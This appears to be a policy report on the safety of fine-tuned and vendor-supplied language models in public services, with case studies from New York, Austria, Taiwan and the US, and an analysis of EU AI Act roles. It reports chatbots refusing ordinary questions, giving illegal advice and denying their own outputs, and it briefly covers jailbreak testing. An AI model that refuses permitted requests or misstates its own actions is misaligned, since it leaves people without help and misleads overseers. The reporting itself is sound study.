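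*R1dacted* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It collected over 10,000 prompts that are censored by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The censorship transferred imperfectly to models distilled from R1, meaning models trained on its outputs. A government could therefore get a Chinese model's censorship from a base model released under another company's name.

A model's values can differ from those common in its developer's country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of people in both countries. All 20 models' answers were closer to the Americans', and asking in Chinese made only a slight difference. A public body in a third country may therefore not want a model's American answers about family or authority any more than its avoidance of topics that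 are sensitive in Beijing, and one model can have both.

A fine-tuned model can also inherit weak safety in smaller languages, and testing only in English can miss it completely. The team behind PLLuM, a family of Polish models, tested two models it had considered building on, using new harmful prompts in English and Polish. *PLLuM* (2025) reports that Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.32% of the English prompts and 24.27% of the Polish ones. An older public test had shown a much smaller gap, with 0.74% in English and 3.51% in Polish. The chat version of Mistral Nemo, from the French company Mistral, did slightly worse in English than in Polish on the new prompts, so the size and direction of the gap depend on the model.

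### National models on foreign weights

PLLuM's intended uses include public administration, and all its base models are foreign: Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Mistral Nemo and Mixtral from Mistral. The team compared its models with Meta's and Mistral's own chat versions on 18,656 harmful and 9,724 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model answered unsafely and the share of harmless prompts that it refused.

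| Base | Unsafe: developer's chat version | Unsafe: PLLuM before safety training | Unsafe: PLLuM after safety training | Harmless prompts refused: developer's version | Harmless prompts refused: PLLuM after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 78.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 21.9% | 77.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
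| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3% | 70.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% |

PLLuM started from raw versions of Meta's and Mistral's models, which had no safety training, so the high figures before PLLuM added its own don't measure damage to the companies' safety work. Those figures show how a raw model behaves if a government teaches it the national language and how to follow instructions, but doesn't train it for safety. The low figures come from PLLuM's own team, which had trained its models against attacks, so an outside test with unfamiliar attacks might find more failures.

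More than 30 trained annotators wrote most of the prompts, and people ranked competing answers so that training could favour the better ones. The team also machine-translated existing English data, but only about 5% of those examples passed human checking.

Singapore's SEA-LION project, funded by the country's National Research Foundation, has switched foreign base models several times. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions built on Llama and Google's Gemma, and *OpenSeal* (2026) describes later ones built on Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The latest models are built on Nemotron 3, from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the team continued the smaller model's pretraining on 150 billion tokens (word fragments), then trained it to follow instructions. Finally, it merged each model's weights with those of a version that NVIDIA had trained further, so the finished weights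 can't be separated into NVIDIA's work and Singapore's.

The larger SEA-LION model's safety scores were higher than those of NVIDIA's model in Tamil (65.55, up from 0) and Malay (34.73, up from 21.35), but lower in Indonesian (49.32, down from 55.19) and Filipino (41.89, down from 45.18). A shortage of text can't explain both declines, because the pretraining data gave Indonesian heavy weight, although it included no dedicated Filipino text. The scores measure whether a model can identify culturally inappropriate prompts and answers, not whether it refuses to write them. *SEA-HELM* (2025), which introduced the test suite, calls passing its safety tests necessary but not sufficient.

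Ukrainian adaptations also start from Google's models. MamayLM's developers continued the pretraining of Gemma 3 and merged models, according to *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026). *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compared MamayLM and another adaptation, Lapa, with the exact Gemma versions they came from, under identical settings. The study measured grammar, but its design would suit a safety test well because it isolates what the adaptation changed.

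In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of models that companies and institutions present as national alternatives, including a Thai and a Nordic model built on Llama 3, by trying to jailbreak them. They concluded that developers of such models had often neglected even basic safety standards. Despite its local training, the Nordic model also did far worse on questions about Norwegian society than GPT-4o and models from France and China.

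### What reduces the loss

The most direct remedy is to mix safety examples into the training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained a Mistral and a Llama model on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They added 350 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers, to each set of 5,000 task examples. By the end, the Mistral model's rate of harmful answers had fallen by an average of 51.1 points, but its rate of refusing harmless requests had risen by 53.4 points.

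That second figure comes from harmless questions chosen because they look dangerous, so an ordinary tax service wouldn't see such a large rise. A health or police service might, since its users have good reasons to ask about overdoses or weapons. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a team that checked only those would not have noticed.

A gentler method used the same 500 examples but trained the model to keep its original probabilities for each word in those answers. In the Mistral model, this lowered harmful answers by 5.4 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by 5.1 points. Because the method largely preserves the original model's behavior, including its faults, a public body would need new safety examples in Polish if the base model was already unsafe in that language.

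Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers does less damage to its safety training, but this method is little use to a public body that wants to teach the model something it couldn't already write.

A filter that runs on a separate model works even if fine-tuning has weakened the main model's refusals. If the service uses its fine-tuned model to screen questions as well as answer them, one round of training can weaken both the screening and the refusals. Cao and colleagues' probes might also work as filters, because they still recognised harmful requests after fine-tuning. However, only a public body that hosts the model itself could use them, and they were less accurate on requests from sources outside their training data.

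### Which tests to run again

A developer's unfavourable test results for the base model remain useful after fine-tuning. If the base model contained dangerous knowledge, avoided certain political subjects or was easy to jailbreak in Polish, a public body should assume that its own version has the same fault until a test shows otherwise. Facts about unchanged parts also still hold. For example, SEA-LION kept NVIDIA's tokeniser, which cuts text into fragments and handles Khmer, Lao and Tamil inefficiently, using about five times as many fragments as the project's earlier tokeniser.

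Good test results for the base model may not hold after fine-tuning, so a public body needs to repeat any test in which the base model refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones, treated groups fairly or got facts right. It should also ask the fine-tuned model everyday questions unrelated to the training data, because that is where emergent misalignment appears. The developer's English results can't replace tests in the language citizens use, and translated prompts may be too easy.

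The comparison should put the same questions to the base and the modified model under the same settings, as the Ukrainian grammar study did. It has to test the exact weights the service will use, since repeating the same fine-tuning could give a result that differs by 26 points. It also helps to ask each question several times, because Fraser and colleagues got noticeably different scores from one unchanged model. People should read a sample of the answers, because an automatic judge can label a nonsensical answer as dangerous.

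The final round of tests has to use the complete service, including its system prompt, documents and filters. Testing has to start over whenever the adapter or base model changes, and SEA-LION has used base models from four companies in about two years.

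## What went wrong in public services built this way, and who answered?

When a public body tests a service too little before launch, its users find the faults. New York City, Austria's employment service, a research institute in Taiwan and the US federal government all put chatbots online, and reporters or ordinary users then found embarrassing answers. New York and the federal government bought from American companies, so neither case involved a foreign supplier, but the work was divided in the same way.

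### New York City's business chatbot

New York launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. Microsoft supplied the AI through its Azure cloud service, and a technology contractor, Nuvalence, worked on the tool with the city's small business department. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, worked with THE CITY, a local news organisation, to test the chatbot and published the results on 29 March 2024. When reporters asked questions a shopkeeper or landlord might ask, the chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, a practice the city had outlawed in 2020. It also said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of public rent support. The law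 forbids this except in rare circumstances, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). In the original investigation, which HackerNoon republished as *Businesses are being told to break the law*, a housing expert called the worst of the information "dangerously inaccurate".

The Associated Press found more errors a few days later, which it reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024). The chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or not disclosing a pregnancy, and that a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by a rat if the owner assessed the damage and told the customers.

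These answers probably had more than one cause. Wilkins, in *Fight City Hall*, quotes an answer about tips that gave relevant information and then drew a false conclusion from it. In that case, the search had apparently found the right material and the model misread it. In the answer about cash, the search may have missed the ban, or the 2,000 pages may not have covered it. The answers also changed from one attempt to the next. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent from a landlord who doesn't make repairs, the chatbot answered with a flat no. The Markup then asked the same question twice in the same words, and both replies were very different from the one the lawyer got. The reporters suspected that someone was changing the system as they tested it, but they couldn't see who was making the changes or what the changes were.

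The city left the chatbot online and rewrote the warning, which had mentioned "incorrect, harmful or biased content". In the new version, the city called the chatbot a beta product and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes. The city had changed the page around the chatbot, but the model's input evidently didn't include the new warning.

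Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but said that "this is how it's done" with new technology, and promised "the best chatbot system on the globe". A spokesperson for the city's technology office pointed to the warnings, TechRadar reported in *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. Microsoft said it was working with city staff to make the answers accurate and keep them tied to the city's documents. It didn't say which part had failed or whose part it was. That March, before the story broke, the commissioner for small businesses had said "That can't happen to government" about a lawsuit over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot.

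### The audit and the closure

The city's comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, examined the whole MyCity programme almost two years later. By then the city had widened the chatbot's scope from business to all city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that the chatbot often refused to answer questions. It rejected some about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, replying that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. The technology office itself had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that the chatbot failed on 23, including one about who the mayor was.

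Small changes in wording could change the answer. When the auditors asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", they got nothing useful, but when they asked about a "5 year old kid", they got a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. The auditors warned that this would most affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

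The technology office claimed that more than 95% of the answers were accurate. The auditors objected that it had based this on the number of prompts it had recorded, not the number of questions asked. Measured against the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The two sides also disagreed about complaints, each preferring the figure that supported its case. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of them were unhappy. Those 50 unhappy ratings were 71% of all ratings but about 2.3% of the number of questions. Neither percentage measures how often the answers were wrong, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating and someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

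Officials explained the inconsistent answers by telling the auditors that a generative AI system may not always give the same answer. The auditors added that the office kept updating the data behind the chatbot. A new model version from Microsoft could also change the answers, and a user could not tell the difference. The audit measured how the chatbot failed but did not establish why, even though the comptroller could demand documents that journalists could not. The office rejected a recommendation to probe the chatbot for flaws, saying that it already did so. As evidence, it sent a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

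Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, decided to end the chatbot while looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), written jointly with THE CITY, reports that a member of his transition team had read the press investigation and suggested the cut. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, after more than two years online, and posted a note that its "beta test has ended".

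The city reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on building the chatbot's foundations, but it is hard to say how much of that went to Microsoft. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of large technology companies, told the city council that the financial details of the Microsoft contract were unclear. City & State reported in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) that, after the chatbot's closure, Mamdani's administration had begun to embrace AI again by July 2026.

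### Austria's careers chatbot

The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), Austria's public employment service, opened a careers chatbot called the Berufsinfomat on 3 January 2024. For each question, the software looked up material in AMS databases on occupations and training, then sent both to OpenAI's servers, which were outside the EU at the time. GoodGuys, an AI company, supplied the software, and the federal computing centre, BRZ, put it into operation. Nobody trained or fine-tuned a model for the service.

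Users soon noticed that the chatbot recommended science courses to men and humanities to women, according to the OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024). The day after the launch, the newspaper Der Standard commented that anyone who buys chatbot software off the shelf and ignores ChatGPT's prejudices should not be surprised by the result. Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits quoted this remark in *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI* (2024), a parliamentary question to the minister responsible.

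That question produced the most detailed official account of any of these failures. Kocher (2024), then minister for labour and the economy, told parliament that the AMS's department for women's employment had examined the chatbot in December 2023 and asked for corrections. The contractor worked on them, but some were still unresolved at the launch, so the AMS opened the service knowing that its own specialists weren't satisfied.

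The stereotypes probably came from OpenAI's model. Mader, who is responsible for careers information at the AMS, explains in *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort* (2026) that the chatbot was meant to answer mainly from the service's own sources, but that the AMS could not completely stop it from drawing on general knowledge. He says this knowledge doesn't always fit the AMS's principles, and gives stereotyped job suggestions as an example. According to Kocher's answer, the team had deliberately let the model use more of its general knowledge before the launch, so that it could answer questions that weren't about occupations. That decision about the public layer made stereotyped answers more likely.

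The team made the repair entirely in the public layer. It searched the roughly 140,000 questions users had asked by 20 January for words connected with gender and found about 5,000. It put together roughly 1,000 test questions and used them to develop an AI check that flags new questions needing special treatment. The software rewrites a flagged question in a neutral form, searches the AMS databases with that version, and gives the model extra instructions for writing the answer. In an invented example, a girl writes that she likes working with her hands, and the software searches for jobs that suit someone who likes working with their hands.

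The team tested the check on questions that should trigger it and on random questions, most of which should not. The team also made similar changes for nationality, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Kocher wrote that changing the prompt alone would certainly not have been enough, which fits the evidence that models don't always follow instructions. He didn't say how far the stereotypes had declined, so outsiders can't verify the improvement.

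The AMS was less forthcoming about the software. Users who inspected the code reported serious errors and possible security holes. In *Berufsinfomat*, another parliamentary question, the MPs Hoyos-Trauttmansdorff and Loacker (2024) say that the AMS wouldn't discuss the quality of the code and said the product's design was up to the contractor. They also asked whether the AMS had paid too much and whether it was preparing legal action. A start-up had built a similar chatbot within minutes with a €23-a-month ChatGPT subscription. The AMS replied that its own tool was adapted to its purposes and data, and that the price included licences, design and months of trials.

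By the end of 2023, the Berufsinfomat had cost €275,160, about two thirds of it for the federal computing centre. Kocher expected it to cost up to €231,978 more in the first three months of 2024, when the contractors were repairing the service as well as running it. The AMS had chosen GoodGuys without asking for other offers. The AMS still runs the Berufsinfomat, and staff meet every month to review its content and the negative feedback.

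### A Taiwanese model with a Chinese president

In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a trial model called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online. A small team had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to improve its traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The model was a research demonstration rather than a public service, but people encountered it on a state institution's website.

When asked simple questions, the model named Xi Jinping as the country's leader and gave Taiwan's national day as 1 October, which is China's. It gave its nationality as "Chinese", according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line*. Academia Sinica quickly withdrew the model.

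There are two accounts of the cause. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) blames the fine-tuning data. The team had converted instruction data from the mainland from simplified to traditional characters without changing the content, so an answer about "our country" still meant China. But Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at the academy, told the Taipei Times (2023) that the source was Chinese web content that had reached the chatbot through Llama 2. If he is right, the fault came from Meta's base model.

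Both may be true, since fine-tuning can strengthen a tendency the base model already has. Asking an unmodified Llama 2 the same questions would help to separate the two. The fine-tuning explanation seems more likely, because the team used a Chinese collection of sample answers, and fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate such answers. Even if the problem came from Llama 2, a few questions about Taiwan before the release would have revealed it.

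*Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that the academy described the model as the partial result of individual researchers' work, not an official product. The researcher in charge said the team had not designed it for questions about the national day and the constitution, but users had no way of knowing that. Taiwan's science council was already working on TAIDE, a separate model that also started from Llama. Its developers added data only from local sources, such as government documents, newspapers and university material.

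### America.gov's first two days

President Trump launched America.gov, the federal chatbot built with Google, on 29 September 2026. Its answers soon contradicted claims he had made, including his false claim to have won the 2020 election. A day later it had stopped answering some political questions, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision.

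The chatbot's first answers were correct, so the problem for citizens began when those answers changed. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) mentions speculation that the administration had interfered, but also reports that the chatbot kept debunking other claims by the president. A change within a day that affects only some subjects looks more like a new instruction or filter than a retrained model. A government can use either to remove true statements from a service as easily as false ones. Here, the government or Google could have added one, and users can't tell which of them did because the refusal would look the same.

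The chatbot also strayed from its subject. Dent (2026), in *US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist*, found that it would rewrite the poem that closes the video game Minecraft and then deny having done so. The denial, like the New York chatbot's answer about professional advice, was a false statement by a chatbot about itself. Anyone investigating a fault should therefore not rely on the chatbot's own explanation.

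### Services that found faults earlier

Of the services described so far, Britain's GOV.UK Chat has the best published evaluation. The Government Digital Service first ran two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. It opened the chatbot to all users of the app only after its measured accuracy had reached 90%.

That lies within the 84.8% to 92.7% that New York's auditors calculated for a chatbot the next mayor called unusable. The figures aren't comparable, because the British agency fails an answer that misses any one of its standards, whereas New York's office left out answers it had marked as having room for improvement. Both bodies also graded their own service. An accuracy percentage means little without the questions and marking rules, and outsiders can't check it if a public body publishes nothing else. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*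 adds that a model can beat a person on a chosen measure and still be part of a less reliable service.

The British chatbot has made mistakes too. In tests by LITRG and Which?, it gave wrong tax answers and refused questions it could reasonably have answered. Unlike New York's chatbot, it has not been caught repeatedly telling people to break the law, and its makers had published their error rate before outsiders looked for errors.

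Canada's government is testing a similar service, AI Answers. To improve its searches, the software now translates questions in other languages into English first, and it can turn a long question into a short search query (Canadian Digital Service, 2025). A similar step might have helped New York's chatbot, which had trouble with the word order in a question about summer camps, but the audit doesn't establish whether the search or a filter caused that failure.

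### How often outsiders could find the cause

| Service | Who exposed the fault | Likely faulty part | How well outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot | Reporters, later auditors | The model's reading of a passage on tips; for other errors, the search, documents or filters | Partly, from one quoted answer |
| Berufsinfomat | Users and the press, after warnings inside the AMS | Stereotypes in OpenAI's model, to which the public layer gave more room | Well, once officials had explained it |
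| CKIP-Llama-2-7b | Users | Mainland data used in fine-tuning, perhaps also Llama 2 | Partly, because the academy named its data |
| America.gov | Users and the press | Probably a new instruction or filter, from the government or Google | Hardly at all |
| GOV.UK Chat | A tax charity and a consumer group | The search or the model's reading of a page | Hardly at all |

Questioning the chatbot did not settle the cause in any of the five cases. The Austrian case is the clearest because parliament could make a minister answer in writing and an official later spoke openly. In Taiwan, critics could work from the academy's list of training data. Both explanations came from the public side and concerned things it knew about, such as its data and its decisions before the launch. Mader and Lee could only infer from the chatbots' answers what OpenAI's or Meta's training had contributed.

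No one has traced any of these faults to an update by the model's developer, but that is only weak evidence that updates are harmless. New York's chatbot gave different answers to the same question, and a new model version is one possible reason. GOV.UK Chat had to change models when Amazon retired Sonnet 4, and a user who gets a worse answer now can't tell whether the change caused it. To find out, an investigator would need a dated record of model versions and answers to the same set of questions from before and after the change.

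### Who answered, and who paid

The public body had to explain the failure in every case, because the service carried its name. It often tried to shift some of the blame. The AMS pointed to its contractor, Academia Sinica to individual researchers, and New York to the "beta" label on its service. Among the model companies, Microsoft promised to help, but in his eleven-page answer Kocher mentions OpenAI only as the supplier of the model and describes no role for it in the repair.

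Governments also had to make the corrections themselves. Austria rebuilt the steps around its model but left the model unchanged, Taiwan withdrew its model, and New York edited warnings and narrowed what its chatbot would discuss. A chatbot that refuses more questions gives less illegal advice, but it also turns away people with ordinary questions about childcare.

No fine, supplier refund or compensation for a misled user has come to light in any of these cases. Taxpayers paid for the chatbots and their repair, and New York then scrapped its service. As far as anyone knows, the contractors kept their fees. Officials faced the political consequences, but these came slowly. Adams had already left office when his successor used the chatbot as an example of waste.

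Users carried the remaining risk. A restaurant owner who believed the chatbot and took a share of the tips would still have broken the law, and the waiters would have lost the money in the meantime. New York warned the owner to check every answer, which assumes he knew enough to doubt it. Nobody has counted how many people acted on such answers. There may have been no claims because few people did, or because those who did never connected their trouble with a chatbot.

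### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The errors that become news are easy to recognise. Anyone in Taiwan can see that Xi Jinping isn't their president, and an answer about rat-bitten cheese readily attracts press coverage. But only an expert will notice a wrong income threshold in a reply about a heating payment. The known cases therefore overrepresent absurd and political mistakes compared with less obvious ones that cause someone to lose a benefit.

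Official registers do little to correct this. The OECD's incident monitor lists press articles about the Austrian chatbot, and a fault that no journalist has written about is unlikely to appear there. The monitor labels both its summary of the case and its reasons for calling it an incident "AI generated". The OECD's separate directory of government AI policies describes the same chatbot as a way to inform the public and mentions the gender bias only as something that an update reduced, so someone who read only that entry would hardly suspect that there had been a scandal.

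Mistakes are also easier to find when they leave a record. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five episodes in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents. A reader can look up a citation in a published document months later and find that the study doesn't exist. But a chatbot's answer usually disappears when the user closes the page, and the next person may get a different one. Systems that only civil servants use are even harder to check, because outsiders can't ask them questions.

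Reporters' tests are selective too, because reporters choose questions that are likely to go wrong and publish the worst replies. Their tests therefore can't show how often a typical user was misled. The Markup's investigation proves that New York's chatbot gave illegal advice on several common subjects, but it doesn't show how often. Estimating that would take a random sample of real questions, with the answers marked by people who know the law and don't work for the service. New York had the questions but never published such a test.

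## Is the public body a provider or a deployer under the EU AI Act?

Austria's employment service bought the software for the Berufsinfomat, which it launched in January 2024, and trained nothing itself. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force seven months later, a body in that position would probably still be both a provider and a deployer, the Act's two main roles. The provider of a sensitive system has to test it, document it and declare that it meets the rules, while a deployer mostly has to use it as instructed and monitor it.

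### Two roles that one body can hold

Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not anyone pays. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as any such person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Under these definitions, a public authority can be a provider, a deployer or both.

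A city that has a chatbot built and opens it to residents under the city's name is both the provider and the deployer. It is the provider because it has put the system into service, even if it doesn't sell the chatbot. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, as Schnurr, a professor of information systems, points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. The city is also the deployer because, by running the chatbot, it uses the system under its own authority.

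Recital 81 of the Act implies that a public authority can be a provider. It allows public authorities that put high-risk systems into service for their own use to follow a national or regional quality management system, and the Act requires quality management systems only of providers.

Hiring a contractor doesn't change who the provider is. Under Article 3(3), a company that builds a chatbot to order but doesn't release it under its own name is not the provider, even if it wrote all the code. The Austrian service replied that the design was up to its contractor, but under the Act the provider's duties would not have moved to that company.

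### Is a body that only calls a model just a deployer?

A public body that adds components such as a user interface to an AI model can be the provider of the resulting system, while the model developer remains the provider of the model. According to recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds such components. Claude, for example, is a general-purpose AI model, while GOV.UK Chat is a system built on it. People often claim that anyone who reaches a model through the developer's interface is only a deployer, but they are confusing the model with the system.

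Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends a prompt template, a job description and a batch of CVs through the interface and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Although the company does not change the model's weights, Schnurr concludes that it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the licensed system a new purpose.

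A public body is a deployer when its officials use a vendor's finished assistant under the vendor's name. A ready-made chatbot with a town's crest on it is harder to classify. The town hasn't developed the chatbot and arguably hasn't had it developed either, so the vendor probably remains the provider. That reading becomes weaker the more the vendor tailors the product to the town's order, and the Act's definition of a provider doesn't set a threshold for how much tailoring is enough to make the town the provider. A body that retrains the model faces a separate test, which can make it the provider of the model as well.

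### Which public services are high-risk

Being the provider adds few duties for a simple information chatbot but many for a high-risk system. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas and, within each, the specific uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain these uses with examples. The table gives examples from the four areas that matter most for public services.

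| Area | High-risk uses | Uses outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and services | Judging eligibility; granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming a benefit; ranking applications; flagging possible fraud | Telling staff which office should handle an application; matching people with support services using anonymised data |
| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim; lie detection; judging the reliability of evidence; profiling suspects | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
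| Migration | Lie detection; assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum, visa or residence applications; identifying people | Answering applicants' common questions; booking appointments; reporting the status of an application |
| Justice | Helping a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | A chatbot on a court's website that explains procedures and deadlines; keyword searches of case law |

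Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if an official signs every decision, because the Act requires human oversight of such systems anyway. For example, the European Commission's draft treats a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit as high-risk. Splitting a system into parts that look harmless doesn't avoid the classification, because the draft treats the parts as one system if together they influence individual decisions.

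Small differences can decide whether a system is high-risk. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim for care benefits is high-risk, but one that only looks up facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, can qualify for an exception. The draft leaves tax remission out of the benefits category, even though tax relief can be worth as much to a family as a benefit.

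None of the draft's benefits examples covers a public chatbot that asks a resident about their income and replies that they don't qualify. The reply looks like information, because the resident hasn't applied for anything. But the draft classifies a system as high-risk if it checks people's eligibility for health screening before inviting them, and they haven't applied either. GOV.UK Chat's flat "No" to a question about repaying a heating payment was close to this kind of personal assessment. A European city with a similar chatbot can't be sure whether it is high-risk.

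The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### The four exceptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets one of four conditions:

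- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an application.

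The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, that is, one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or reliability. A tool can hardly rank benefit claimants by need without profiling them.

The provider itself decides whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. A supervisory authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can punish it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

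The exceptions depend heavily on people doing what the provider expects, as the example of summaries shows. The draft exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, because the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. But a summary leaves things out, and a busy official may never open the original. The summary could also contain a false conclusion, like the one New York's chatbot produced from relevant material about tips. The exception would still apply, because classification depends on the system's intended use.

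### What an information chatbot owes

Chatbots that only explain rules and procedures mostly fall under the lighter Article 50. Article 50(1) requires the provider to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A city that built its own chatbot has this duty itself, as the provider. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not postpone it.

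Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-detectable form, with some exceptions. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Under Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff understand AI. The July amendments softened this duty, so they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

None of these duties requires the answers to be correct. New York's business chatbot and the Austrian careers chatbot would probably have been in this lighter category if the Act had applied to them. Their operators would have had to tell users that they were talking to an AI, which the users already knew or could easily guess. The Act's requirements for accuracy and human oversight would not have covered the illegal advice or the stereotyped job suggestions, although other laws, such as those against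 discrimination, could still apply.

### Becoming the provider of someone else's system

A public body that starts as a deployer can become a provider in any of three ways under Article 25(1), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces as amended.

The simplest way for a public body to become a provider is to put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A benefits office that buys an eligibility checker and offers it under its own name takes on the provider's duties, although a contract can allocate them differently. The Act allows for such contracts only in this case, not when a body becomes a provider in other ways.

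A body also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. The third way is to change the purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. The Act explicitly includes general-purpose systems here. In all three cases, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, though it may still have to help the new provider.

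Whether the third route applies can depend on the vendor's marketing. If a vendor presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The assistant would then be high-risk from the start, and the vendor would be its provider. A benefits office that used it to rank claims would remain a deployer because it would not have changed the assistant's purpose. The office would become the provider if the vendor had clearly excluded such uses.

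An exclusion in the small print isn't enough if the vendor's advertising promotes the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and says this may set a high bar for vendors. It notes that many vendors mention public-sector decisions among the uses of their products. Vendors therefore have a good reason to exclude such uses everywhere, which would leave more public bodies as providers.

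### Which changes are substantial

A change to a high-risk system is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the first conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and if it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. EU product law uses a similar test, and according to its official guide, tests of unaffected parts needn't be repeated.

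Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys a system for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as using the system for all vacancies, retraining it on the past year's applications or changing the scoring weights in the vendor's own settings. New weights can change who gets an interview even though the code and training data stay the same. It is also harder to classify the change when the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

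A provider that plans for many kinds of change in its first assessment has fewer to reassess later, so Schnurr describes the scope of that assessment as a strategic choice. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act specifically allows changes that the provider planned and documented at the start.

To make the test more predictable, Schnurr proposes that official guidance distinguish four kinds of change. They correspond closely to the parts that a public body controls:

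- Changes to the model include fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback and distillation.
- Changes to the system include new tools, new data sources and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.
- Changes to safeguards include different filters or safety thresholds.
- Changes to oversight include new arrangements for human review, monitoring or control.

The experiments described earlier support looking beyond the model, because adding documents could weaken refusals even with the weights unchanged. A benefits office could also make its system riskier without any technical change, by halving the time officials have to check each recommendation. The typology shows where to look for a substantial modification, but it doesn't define how large a change has to be to count.

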